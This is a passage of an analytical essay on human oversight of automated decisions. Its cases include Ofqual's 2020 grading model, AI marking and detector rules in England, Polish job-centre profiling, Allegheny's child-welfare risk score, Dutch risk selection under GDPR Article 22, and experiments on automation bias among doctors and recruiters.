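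The pupils' teachers could not change the grades, and the officers who could reject them did not know the pupils. A lawyer for Ofqual could reply that Article 22 does not require one person to do everything, and that examiners and senior awarders share the work in a normal year too. But senior awarders can normally read pupils' scripts, whereas in 2020 the officers never received the teachers' reasons. IAPP's *A forgotten right gets into action in UK A-level controversy* concedes that it is debatable whether the decision on the grades was entirely automated, since teachers provided valuable input, but concludes that it appeared to be. That is the better view for the larger classes, but Ofqual was right about the smallest ones, where the teacher's grade stood.

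The distinction between profiling a school and profiling a pupil is a weak defence for Ofqual. The model used earlier pupils' results to predict what that year's pupils would achieve, then gave each of them an individual grade. SCHUFA's credit score is also a prediction based on group data, and the Court of Justice still treated it as a decision about the individual, although that ruling came three years later and does not bind British courts.

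No court decided the question. The ICO's statement of 14 August, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Potential data protection challenges to A-level results* (2020), only reported Ofqual's position. After the withdrawal, the ICO told GRC World Forums that it was still making enquiries. Blake Morgan's *Big data and algorithms* (2020) notes that many commentators disputed Ofqual's claim.

The grades could still have been lawful after a ruling against Ofqual, because legislation can authorise automated decisions. In that case, under UK law at the time, pupils could have asked for the decision to be reconsidered or for a new one that was not solely automated. This would have mattered because Ofqual's guidance allowed only schools and colleges to appeal. If pupils had made such a request for one in ten of their 281,000 lowered grades, and each request had taken half an hour, the work would have taken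 about 14,000 hours.

Norway's data protection authority took a different approach to the International Baccalaureate, which had also cancelled its exams. Mishcon de Reya reports that the authority intended to order the organisation to redo its grades because they were inaccurate and because it was unfair to base them on how other pupils at the same school had performed. Cornerstone Barristers' *Legal action threatened over model 'standardising' A-level Grades* shows that Parfitt-Ford's lawyers made similar arguments. The principles of fairness and accuracy apply whether or not a human took part, so a pupil relying on them does not have to prove that the teacher's role was too small.

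### Automated essay scoring in Texas

The 2020 model awarded grades without any exam answers. Automated essay scoring assesses what a pupil wrote, but often no person reads it. The Texas Tribune reported in April 2024 that software would score the written answers in the state's school tests, known as STAAR, and that people would then rescore about a quarter of them. The Texas Education Agency had prepared the software with about 3,000 human-scored answers. The agency expected to need fewer than 2,000 temporary scorers, compared with about 6,000 the year before, and to save $15 million to $20 million a year.

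An answer goes to a human scorer if the software gives its own score a low confidence rating, or if the answer is of an unfamiliar kind, such as one with a lot of slang. The agency also sends human scorers a random sample of answers. They can read the whole answer and change the score. They do not know the pupil, which is an advantage in a writing test because they are supposed to judge only the text.

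No human reads the other three-quarters of the answers. Suppose the software scores 1,000 answers, 800 of them with high confidence, and gets 40 of those 800 wrong. If people rescore the 200 low-confidence answers and a random 50 of the high-confidence ones, they will find two or three of the 40 errors on average. The random sample lets the agency estimate how often the software is wrong. But by the ICO's reasoning, the scores that nobody rechecks would still be solely automated, as with an employer's spot checks.

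A pupil's family can have a person rescore a written answer, normally through the school district. The state waives the $50 fee if the score rises. The appeal is meaningful because the scorer has the complete answer, although the fee may deter a district from challenging many scores at once.

### AI-assisted marking in England

In January 2026 Ofqual (2026) restated that using AI as the sole mechanism for awarding marks in England breaks its rules, which require a human judgement. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work*, a notice from an awarding body, explains that Ofqual defines an assessor as a person who uses criteria to judge a learner's attainment. The requirement for human judgement also covers work that schools and colleges mark themselves.

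The Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), which represents the largest exam boards, applies a similar rule to teachers. Haileybury Turnford's *JCQ updated AI rules and guidance May 2025* (2025), one school's summary, tells staff not to use AI tools as the sole basis for marking. Within that limit, *Using AI to assist marking and feedback*, from the awarding body NCFE, lets schools and colleges use AI to help mark work for NCFE qualifications without asking permission, as long as they inform NCFE. They need permission only to put NCFE's own material into an AI model.

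The word "sole" causes the same difficulty here as "solely" does in Article 22. Suppose a teacher has 30 pieces of coursework to mark, and software proposes 34 out of 50 for the first. She has the essay, knows the pupil, and can enter 41 instead if she thinks the essay deserves it. Reading each piece for 15 minutes would take her seven and a half hours, while skimming each for two minutes and accepting the proposed mark would take one hour. The mark sheet doesn't show which she did, and a school that bought the software to save time may be pleased if she skims.

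Having the teacher mark first would help. In a working paper on AI marking, Ofqual distinguishes between software that is the primary marker and software that checks the quality of human marking. When the software checks, the teacher marks all 30 essays herself, and the software then picks out, say, the five where its marks differ most from hers. She or a colleague rereads those. This saves no marking time, but it passes Baum and Laux's test of an independent judgement, and it may catch an essay she marked when tired. Ofqual regards AI as promising for quality assurance and for training markers, but "nowhere near ready" to take over high-stakes marking.

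The eAA, an industry association for digital assessment, has urged Ofqual to move from policy to practice. It argues that assessment has never relied on a single human judgement, and that human markers get tired and drift from the standard. This is a strong argument for using software to check a teacher's marks, but a weaker one for using it to propose them, because the safeguard is then the teacher's review, which tiredness also affects.

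A pupil can ask the school to review a coursework mark before it goes to the exam board, and the board checks a sample of each school's marking. For a written exam, the school can ask the board to review the marking and can then appeal. The review is most useful if the second marker reads the work without knowing the software's proposed mark. As in 2020, a pupil usually needs the school's help to approach the board, but now there is a piece of work to reread.

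### Detectors that start misconduct cases

AI-writing detectors, which estimate how likely it is that a chatbot wrote a text, can also put a pupil's mark in doubt. Under JCQ's rules, pupils who misuse AI in work that counts towards a qualification may be disqualified, so wrongly flagging a pupil's work can do more harm than marking it harshly.

Suppose a school runs 400 pieces of coursework through an AI detector, and AI wrote 20 of them. The detector flags 16 of those 20, but it also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the honest work, which is about 8 pieces. One flag in three is false, even though the detector correctly clears 98 per cent of the honest work. Error rates can be much worse for some groups. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on 91 English essays that non-native speakers wrote for a language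 exam. On average, the detectors wrongly classed 61 per cent of the essays as AI-generated. The detectors have changed since then, but a school still needs to know how its own tool performs on work by pupils who are learning English.

When software flags a pupil's text as copied, a teacher can compare it with the source, but when the output is only "87 per cent likely to be AI", she has no source to check. Rereading the essay helps little, because neither clumsy nor unusually smooth sentences show who wrote them. She needs other evidence, such as earlier drafts, the document's editing history, work the pupil wrote in class or the pupil's own explanation of the argument. She can get this more easily than most other reviewers could, because she sees the pupil every week.

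According to Digital Watch's *England's Ofqual advises awarding bodies on AI risks in qualifications*, Ofqual advised awarding bodies in April 2026 to treat the results of detection tools as evidence but not to rely on them alone, because the tools produce both false positives and false negatives. Ofqual also suggested preventing disputes by changing how pupils are assessed or by supervising the work.

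In *Harris v. Adams* (2024), a Massachusetts high school had punished a pupil for using AI in a history project, and his parents asked a federal court to order it to change his grade. Software had flagged the text, and the teacher then examined the editing history, which showed that the pupil had spent about 52 minutes in the document, while most of his classmates had spent seven to nine hours. The project also cited books that did not exist. The judge refused the parents' request, finding at that early stage that the school had probably acted reasonably. The school could defend its decision because of what the teacher found after the software flagged the text.

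In England, who decides a case of suspected misuse depends on when the suspicion arises. According to Haileybury Turnford's summary, teachers should follow the school's own policy if they suspect misuse before the pupil has signed the declaration that the work is hers. If the suspicion arises after she has signed, the school has to report the case to the exam board, which decides on any penalty. The board's staff can read the work and the school's evidence but have never taught the pupil. An appeal to the board generally goes through the head of the school that reported her. She is therefore best protected if the teacher looks for other evidence and hears her side before the school reports the case.

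### Whether the duty rests on the teacher, the school or the board

The General Medical Council holds doctors personally responsible for decisions they make with AI. Teachers in England have no close equivalent for marking. The Teaching Regulation Agency can ban teachers for serious misconduct, which might include deliberately falsifying marks, but it does not deal with careless marking. A teacher who accepts 30 proposed marks without reading the essays is more likely to face her head teacher or an exam board than a professional regulator.

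The main duty rests on exam boards, the organisations that design and award qualifications. Ofqual (2026) regulates them and bars them from using AI as the sole marker. They pass much of this duty on to schools through their own rules. JCQ's *AI Use in Assessments* (2023) is addressed to heads of schools, teachers and assessors, and a *Senior leadership team briefing pack* (2026) asks school leaders to find out which of their qualifications include coursework and to brief their staff on the rules. Teachers also have their own duties when they mark. For example, JCQ's *Instructions for conducting non-examination assessments (Vocational and Technical Qualifications)* forbids them to give credit for help beyond what the qualification allows. In the EU, a school that uses software to evaluate pupils' work has further duties, because the AI Act classes this use as high-risk.

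Placing the duty on institutions has an advantage over the medical model. The school decides which software to buy and how much time teachers get for marking, so it makes sense to hold it responsible for both. But this approach gives individual teachers less support than doctors have. A doctor who refuses to follow an output can cite a professional duty to use her own judgement, while a teacher whose school expects her to accept the software's marks can cite only the exam board's rule that the software must not be the sole basis for a mark.

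Research on AI in universities is often just as vague about who is responsible. In *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?*, Poudyal (2026) analysed the titles and abstracts of 366 publications. The phrase "responsible use" appeared 66 times, but such phrases rarely made clear who was accountable for what. Texts that did assign responsibility mostly assigned it to educators, institutions and policy. The full articles may be more specific. A school with a "responsible use" policy still has to decide who reads students' essays.

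Exam boards could make their rule easier to enforce by requiring teachers to record their own mark before they see the software's. A moderator could then compare the two marks with the final one. A teacher who marked carefully at first would have evidence of it, and if a teacher changed 20 of 30 marks to match the software, the board could ask her why.

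## Caseworkers who see a person through a risk score

A teacher who doubts a proposed mark can reread the essay and talk to the pupil, but a caseworker in a public office may have only one interview, one phone call or a file. Software has often sorted the person before she forms a view. Clerks in Polish job centres almost never changed the software's classification, while child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, often departed from a risk score, and did so more often when the score was wrong. One explanation is that the Allegheny staff had information from outside the score, but the Polish clerks had some too, so this cannot fully explain the difference.

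### Poland's three profiles

From 2014, Polish job centres had to assign each registered unemployed person to one of three profiles, which determined what help the person could get. Profile I was for people who needed little more than job offers. Profile II gave access to most kinds of support, such as training. Profile III was for people whom the software placed furthest from the labour market. They could join only a few programmes, which many local offices did not run.

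Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz (2015) describe the procedure in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland*, a report for the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights organisation in Warsaw. The software used 24 items of information. Some, such as age, sex and disability, came from the person's registration. The clerk collected the rest in an interview, asking, for instance, why the person had trouble finding work. The clerk then picked the closest answer from a list. Each answer was worth 0 to 8 points. The software added up the points to measure the person's distance from the labour market and readiness to work, and derived the profile from the two results.

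Suppose a woman tells the clerk that she could take a factory job if the first bus left before six. None of the listed answers covers this, so the clerk picks the closest one, perhaps that the woman is not fully available. The software then treats her like everyone else with that answer. But the clerk knows about the bus and has the formal authority to change the profile.

Panoptykon reported that clerks changed about 0.6 per cent of profiles. It gave three reasons why they changed so few: they lacked time to consider the details, feared repercussions from their superiors, and believed the process was objective. The questionnaire contributed to the lack of time, because a clerk who has spent the interview filling it in has little time left to consider whether the result makes sense.

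The override rate may miss some disagreement, because a clerk who wanted the woman in profile II could pick a more favourable answer before the software calculated her profile, and nobody would record an override. Few people in Poland defended the low rate as a sign that the system worked well. The Supreme Audit Office criticised the system's results, and the Commissioner for Human Rights challenged its legal basis. In June 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal held that parliament had to specify in a statute which data job centres collected for profiling, instead of leaving this to a ministerial regulation. The ruling concerned who had made the rules and did not depend on how often clerks changed profiles. Parliament abolished the profiles in 2019.

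### Allegheny County's miscalculated scores

Call screeners in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, take reports of suspected child abuse and neglect. They decide with a supervisor whether to "screen in" a report, which means sending an investigator to the family. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses county records, such as earlier child-welfare cases and jail stays, to calculate a score from 1 to 20. The score mainly estimates how likely the county is to remove the child from home within two years.

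The tool does not use what the caller says, so if a neighbour reports that a three-year-old is alone in a flat, the screener knows this but the score does not reflect it. She can also open the family's case records. The county investigates the highest-scoring cases by default, and a screener who disagrees needs a supervisor's approval.

After the launch, a technical fault caused the software to miscalculate some of its inputs, and screeners saw wrong scores without knowing it. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the scores screeners saw and the decisions they made.

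Suppose the tool shows a score of 8 for two reports. The score is correct for the first, but it should have been 16 for the second. Screeners who follow the displayed score will investigate both kinds of report equally often, while screeners who rely on other evidence of risk will investigate the second kind more often.

The screeners' decisions fitted the second pattern. They were less likely to follow a score when it was a wrong estimate of risk, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Their decisions had changed after the tool was introduced, so they were not just ignoring it.

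They may have done this without noticing the errors. A screener might judge a family from the call and the records, then move some way towards the score. If her own judgement corresponds to 16 and the screen shows 8, she reaches 12 by giving each equal weight. That is closer to the correct score than the one on the screen, even though she never suspected a fault. For the family, this protection is nearly as good as detection, but nobody reports the fault and the software keeps producing wrong scores.

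The study has other limits. The fault did not affect families at random, so the affected cases may have differed from the rest in other ways. It also corrupted inputs from administrative records, many of which a screener could look up for herself. It would be harder for her to spot the problem if a model worked as designed but gave too much weight to, say, a parent's use of public services. The recalculated score, which is what the model should have produced, is also an estimate and does not establish whether a child was safe.

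A later study of the same office, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), compared the screeners' decisions with those that the tool alone would have produced. The tool alone would have screened in a share of reports 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. The staff's decisions reduced the gap to 9 points. In its April 2022 report on the research, the Associated Press said that screeners disagreed with the scores about a third of the time. County officials called the research hypothetical, since the county had never let the tool decide alone. That is true, but there is no other way to find out what the staff contributed.

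An evaluation for the county by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) is more favorable to the tool. It found a moderate improvement in the accuracy of decisions to screen children in, but no clear gain in consistency between screeners. Some inconsistency is unavoidable if screeners can use what they hear on the phone, although some may come from their own habits.

### Did outside information make the difference?

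Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed Allegheny staff for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*. Staff relied on the score less when they knew something relevant that the model could not capture. Their reliance also depended on their beliefs about the tool's abilities, on pressure from the organisation, and on whether the tool predicted what they were trying to decide. Screeners want to know whether a child is in danger now, but the score estimates the chance of a removal within two years. Outside information was therefore one of four influences on reliance, even in the office that best supports the explanation.

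A third office shows why information may not be enough. Until 2020 the Dutch benefits service, Dienst Toeslagen, used a risk model to select claims for rent and childcare benefit for manual examination. The officials who examined them had far more than a score, since they could demand payslips, contracts and proof of payment. An investigation by the accountancy firm PwC, recounted in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG* (Çapkurt, 2025), found that the officials knew a claim had scored high but not why. They said they might have searched the evidence extra carefully for the risk, to confirm the score.

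| | Polish job centres | Allegheny hotline | Dutch benefits service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information beyond the output | What the person said in the interview | The caller's account and case records | Documents demanded from the claimant |
| Main purpose of gathering it | To fill in the questionnaire | To decide whether to investigate | To check a claim already marked as risky |
| Obstacle to disagreeing | Little time, fear of superiors | A supervisor's approval for the highest scores | No knowledge of why the model selected the claim |
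| Reported behaviour | Changed about 0.6 per cent of profiles | Departed more often from wrong scores | Sometimes looked for evidence to confirm the score |

The purpose of gathering the information seems to matter more than the amount. The Allegheny screener would have to listen to the caller and read the records even without the tool, so she has information from which to form her own judgement. The Polish clerk asked her questions because the software required the answers. The Dutch official opened the file because the software had flagged it as risky, and a payslip with a missing page looks worse to someone who expects fraud.

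Incentives are the most serious rival explanation. Polish clerks feared their superiors, whereas the county's screeners could disagree with most scores without special permission. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners also resisted wrong scores when they needed approval, which counts against a purely incentive-based account. But needing approval is a much smaller obstacle when a supervisor normally listens to her staff than when she treats every change as a mistake.

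The evidence on training and on the tool's authority is weaker. The county's screeners had done the same job without a score before 2016, and this experience may have protected them more than anything on the screen. If so, the protection could fade as new staff arrive who have never worked without the tool. Belief in the system's objectivity clearly mattered in Poland, but it may have resulted partly from the other conditions, since a clerk with no time to question a profile has a reason to tell herself that it is objective.

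Comparing three offices that differ in so many ways cannot separate these causes. A single office could separate them by giving some of its caseworkers more time, or the reasons for a score, while changing nothing else. Amsterdam came fairly close to giving staff good conditions in a 2023 trial of Slimme Check ("smart check"), which scored applications for social assistance. According to Çapkurt, the model flagged 408 of 1,582 applications. Staff saw the three most important data points behind each flag and worked through six questions before deciding whether to pass the application on for investigation. The city did this partly to keep staff from merely looking for confirmation. The model was better than the manual process at selecting applications worth investigating, but the city dropped it because it could not rule out bias. The trial did not compare these staff with others who received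 only a score, so the effect of the checklist is unknown.

### IPIC and the cost of saying no

The UK Home Office's IPIC tool (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases) makes rejecting a recommendation take more effort than accepting it. The tool uses data about migrants to recommend which cases immigration staff should pursue and how. Privacy International, a campaign group, obtained manuals and impact assessments through freedom of information requests and published its findings in 2024. The group says officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one.

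The Home Office had redacted the documents heavily. They are good evidence of what the software prompts officials to do, but they do not show how often officials reject its recommendations or whether they are right to do so. According to Robert Booth's report in The Guardian in November 2024, the Home Office described IPIC as a rules-based system that helps staff prioritise work, and said that a person reviews each recommendation. In this reply, the department did not dispute the difference in paperwork. Whether the tool counts as AI matters little here, since an official can follow a simple rule as uncritically as a complex model.

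Suppose an official has 40 recommendations to review in an eight-hour day, which is 12 minutes for each. If she rejects eight and each rejection takes 15 minutes to explain, the explanations take two hours and leave her 9 minutes to read each case. If she rejects none, she keeps the full 12 minutes or can go home early. She therefore has a small reason to accept the software's recommendation whenever she is in doubt, even if she never decides to follow it blindly.

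The department has a legitimate reason to want explanations, because they deter arbitrary decisions and can help engineers find faults. The guidance for American doctors creates the same imbalance. The Home Office could remove its own imbalance by requiring a sentence of reasons for every acceptance and rejection, or by asking for reasons in only a random sample of both. It could also publish the override rate.

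### SCHUFA and the Austrian employment service

Public bodies, including the Home Office, commonly reply that a human makes the final decision. Since the SCHUFA ruling, that reply is no longer enough in the EU, because a score can itself be the automated decision if the person who receives it draws strongly on it. Austria's highest administrative court applied this reasoning to a public body within weeks of the ruling.

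The Austrian employment service, AMS, had developed a model to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work and sort them into three groups. People in group A had more than a 66 per cent chance of working for at least three months within the next seven months. Those in group C had less than a 25 per cent chance of working for at least six months within two years, and everyone else was in group B. AMS intended to concentrate its more expensive support on group B. Advisers were to see each jobseeker's group and could change it.

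The published version of the model was a logistic regression, which adds a weight for each characteristic to a total and converts that total into a probability. Being a woman had a weight of −0.14, and caring responsibilities, which counted only for women, had −0.15. A man with a 70 per cent chance has odds of 0.70 ÷ 0.30, or about 2.33. An otherwise identical woman with caring responsibilities has odds of 2.33 × *e*^(−0.29), or about 1.75, which is a chance of 64 per cent. This puts him in group A and her in group B. The lower estimate gets her more support here, but the same weights can also move a woman with poorer prospects from B to C.

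The Austrian data protection authority prohibited the system in August 2020, with effect from January 2021. It found no adequate legal basis and feared that advisers would routinely adopt the software's classification. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the prohibition in December 2020, reasoning that advisers still made the decisions. On 21 December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, the Supreme Administrative Court set that ruling aside. It held that the adviser's final say was not enough to rule out Article 22, and that the lower court had to establish how far the model's result would determine what advisers did.

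That is difficult to establish for a system that AMS had tested but not introduced nationwide. Without an established practice like that of the banks in SCHUFA, a court has to rely more on indirect evidence, such as advisers' instructions, training and appointment lengths. An AMS guideline that advisers should question the classification would help AMS's case, but Polish clerks were also free to change a profile.

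### The Dutch dispute over selection for a check

In the Netherlands, the argument was about an earlier step. The tax administration's software applies selection rules to every income tax return. It issues the assessment automatically unless a rule is triggered, in which case the return may go to an official. When there are too many returns for the staff, a further automated selection reduces the number. Pels Rijcken's *Advies over geautomatiseerde selectietechniek* (2024) gives examples of the rules, which pick out high deductions relative to income, a first year of mortgage interest, or earlier corrections and fines.

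The Dutch act that implements the GDPR generally lets public bodies make automated decisions, but not ones based on profiling. Those require a more specific law, and no sector had one. Much of the government's risk selection was therefore unlawful if selecting someone for a check was a decision under Article 22, with a significant effect on that person.

Pels Rijcken, the law firm that acts as the state's advocate, thought this was probably the case. It argued for considering the possible consequences of the whole selection system, not just the first selection. It cited the Amsterdam rulings on Uber and Ola, in which a driver's average rating had a significant effect because it could indirectly lead to the loss of an account. It also cited a 2020 judgment on SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. The court found that a risk report significantly affected a person's private life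 even if no investigation followed, partly because officials could keep the report for two years. The firm acknowledged that the courts had not given a clear answer on selection for checks.

Asked for a second opinion, the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) reasoned differently in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024). It agreed that selection is itself a decision based on profiling, and observed that software that marks 1 per cent of applications as risky has profiled the other 99 per cent as well. But Article 22 prohibits such a decision only if it has legal or similarly significant effects, and in the authority's view an ordinary check normally has neither. It regards answering questions, supplying receipts and waiting longer for an assessment as inconveniences that anyone who files a return can expect.

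For example, the software may select a first-time buyer's return because new owners often make mistakes with mortgage interest. An official then checks whether this buyer made one. The authority reasons that although the selection was automated, the corrected assessment is a human decision because the official has checked the assumption against the facts. If the return is not selected, the assessment is fully automated, but it follows the taxpayer's own figures and so is not based on profiling. In that case, general administrative law provides the safeguards that Article 22 requires.

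The authority set five conditions for selection without a specific law. The public body must investigate and counter the risk of discrimination beforehand and check for it periodically afterwards. The person may face consequences only after meaningful human involvement. The selection may not automatically have other significant effects, and the person must be able to find out about it. The authority also gave examples of selection that goes beyond ordinary checking. If the computer alone effectively decides on a home visit, and the official does not know how the selection rule works, the decision is solely automated. Selecting the buyer every year because the software selected her once could also affect her significantly, as could sharing her risk status with other agencies.

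The cabinet accepted the advice in December 2024. In its letter, published by the lower house, it described the combined rules as protecting the people concerned (Tweede Kamer, 2024). In March 2025, the then state secretary for justice told the Senate that he saw no sign that the authority was reading Article 22 less strictly than the EU's highest court (Struycken, 2025).

Çapkurt disagrees. She argues that looking for discrimination and informing people are important duties, but that neither these duties nor an official's knowledge of the algorithm determines whether Article 22 applies. Under SCHUFA, that depends on how the score influences what the recipient does, and an official who understands a model perfectly may still order a home visit because of the score alone. Çapkurt also objects that the right to private life requires a sufficiently precise legal basis for profiling, whatever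 Article 22 allows.

She is right to criticise the knowledge test, because knowledge alone is not enough, but the benefits officials who did not know why a claim had scored high were badly placed to test the reason. The authority is also more convincing about one question on a tax return than about benefits. When the risk model selected a childcare claim, the parents might have to produce contracts, hours and payments for several years. The model disproportionately selected people with household incomes below €20,000 and without Dutch nationality, and for them the check itself could be a heavy burden. The authority's exception for repeated and intrusive investigations would cover many of these cases, but only if somebody kept a record of them. PwC could no longer establish whether officials had decided individual parents' cases on the score alone.

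The authority has since questioned whether practice meets its conditions. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), a letter of 8 August, states that the tax administration uses more than 100 selection tools. The selection criteria for more than half of them rested on general experience or had no documented basis. In some cases there was no human involvement, or the administration did not know whether there was any. The authority added that a selection without significant effects does not always need human involvement. It asked for a plan by 1 December 2025 to test the tools, and to consider whether specific legislation was necessary after all. It promised a response in early 2026.

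For *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues (2025) interviewed eleven other public bodies and found that the prohibition did not seem to apply to the tools these bodies described. This conclusion is more reassuring but weaker, because the researchers did not examine the tools in use and some organisations were still working out which ones they had. Many of the organisations interviewed said that selection had no effect on how a caseworker then treated the file.

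The Dutch benefits officials' account gives reason to doubt this, and an organisation could test it. It could mix 100 randomly chosen files with 100 selected ones, then label half of the 200 files high-risk at random before giving them to caseworkers. If caseworkers demanded more documents or made more corrections in the labelled files, the label would be affecting their judgement. The organisation would have to correct any resulting errors before they reached the people concerned.

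## Experiments on whether reviewers catch a system's errors

A benefits office can test whether labels sway its caseworkers by assigning the labels to files at random. To test whether caseworkers catch the system's errors, it also needs to know which outputs are wrong, which nobody knows in daily work. Researchers solve this by using cases with known answers or by planting errors. In their experiments, doctors caught some errors, missed many others and changed some correct outputs to wrong ones. Recruiters and bank staff were as likely to follow a system they knew could discriminate as they were to follow a fair one.

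### Why the override rate proves little

Suppose a bank's software approves or rejects 1,000 loan applications and gets 50 of them wrong. Reviewer A overrides 20 of the wrong decisions. Reviewer B also overrides 20 decisions, but picks them at random. Since one decision in twenty is wrong, she corrects about one error and turns about 19 right decisions into wrong ones.

| | No review | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
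|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Errors corrected | 0 | 20 | about 1 |
| Right decisions spoiled | 0 | 0 | about 19 |
| Errors left | 50 | 30 | about 68 |

The bank would make fewer mistakes without Reviewer B, but her override rate is the same as A's.

When a decision has only two possible answers, every override either removes an error or adds one. If the software makes *W* wrong and *R* right decisions, and the reviewer overrides a share *c* of the wrong ones and a share *s* of the right ones, then

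*errors after review = W − cW + sR*

A reviewer who catches half of the 50 errors corrects 25. She cancels out that benefit if she also overrides 25 of the 950 right decisions, or only 2.6 per cent. A reviewer has to be more careful about overriding software that is more accurate. If the bank buys software that makes 10 errors in 1,000 decisions and the reviewer's habits stay the same, she corrects 5 errors and overrides about 26 right decisions, leaving about 31 errors where the software alone would have left 10.

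The formula counts all mistakes as equally bad, but they often are not. For example, a missed case of sepsis is worse than an unnecessary blood test.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues tested how much wrong suggestions could mislead radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes the experiment. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

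| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got most of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. But the table compares their accuracy with wrong suggestions to their accuracy with right ones, not to their accuracy unaided, so part of the drop comes from losing good advice. A hospital would also probably not tolerate a system that gave wrong suggestions in 12 of 40 cases.

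Experience helped more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI marks, some of which were false alarms. Inexperienced readers called the scans that the software had falsely marked unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it. With so few readers, this is weak evidence that experience can completely protect a doctor from being misled by false alarms.

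*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025. They gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases and let them consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included critical evaluation of its output. About 70 per cent in each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

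The physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed ones scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. That average includes the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap on the three flawed cases was about 28 points. The trial shows that wrong advice can still mislead physicians who have taken a course. It had no untrained group, so the course may have helped, and no group without ChatGPT, so it does not establish whether flawed advice was worse than none.

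The result does not depend much on the physicians' use of ChatGPT-4o, now an old model, because the researchers wrote the errors and the trial measured how physicians responded to plausible wrong answers. Newer models may produce such answers less often, but that does not help a physician recognise one, and she may be less alert if she has not seen an error for months.

### Recruiters and lenders who know that a system may discriminate

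Reviewers may do better if someone warns them about a system's specific flaw. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, and the full report appeared in 2025 as *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*.

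The researchers first had 528 members of the public play the applicants. For hiring, each applicant added up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes. For lending, each received money that tripled in value and decided how much to send back. The researchers then trained models on the results to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

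The professionals then chose between two applicants in each of 12 pairs. A third decided alone, a third saw the fair model's grades and a third saw the generic model's grades. The researchers told the two groups with grades which kind of model had produced them, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants earned money according to how well an applicant they had chosen performed.

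Reviewers were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, and their review did not prevent the generic model's discrimination. The fair model reduced gender bias in their choices but not nationality bias, because they also overrode it to suit their own preferences. Italian and German reviewers tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality.

EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision making* (2024), an earlier account of the study, reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". The two accounts are compatible, because people who pay little attention to either model will follow both about equally. Ignoring the software does not necessarily make a reviewer's judgments fairer.

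The generic models were also more accurate on the researchers' measure, at about 91 per cent compared with 84.5 per cent for the fair ones, although the researchers warn that their method may overstate how well the models generalise. Participants who wanted to maximise their earnings therefore had some reason to follow the discriminatory model. Real employers can create the same conflict. In interviews with 13 of the participants, interviewees said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the model.

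### When review makes good outputs worse

Doctors also reject good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly gave half of a group of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 alongside their usual resources. Those with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with access to GPT-4 evidently could have given better answers than they did, though the comparison with GPT-4 alone was exploratory.

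Two later trials found that physicians did benefit from language models. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, summarises both. In the 2025 trial, on managing patients' care, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians did better with AI whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. Physicians with the model did not clearly outperform the model alone in either trial.

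Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a language-model tool that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and could keep or change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. After seeing CORA's answers, the physicians corrected 110 of their wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

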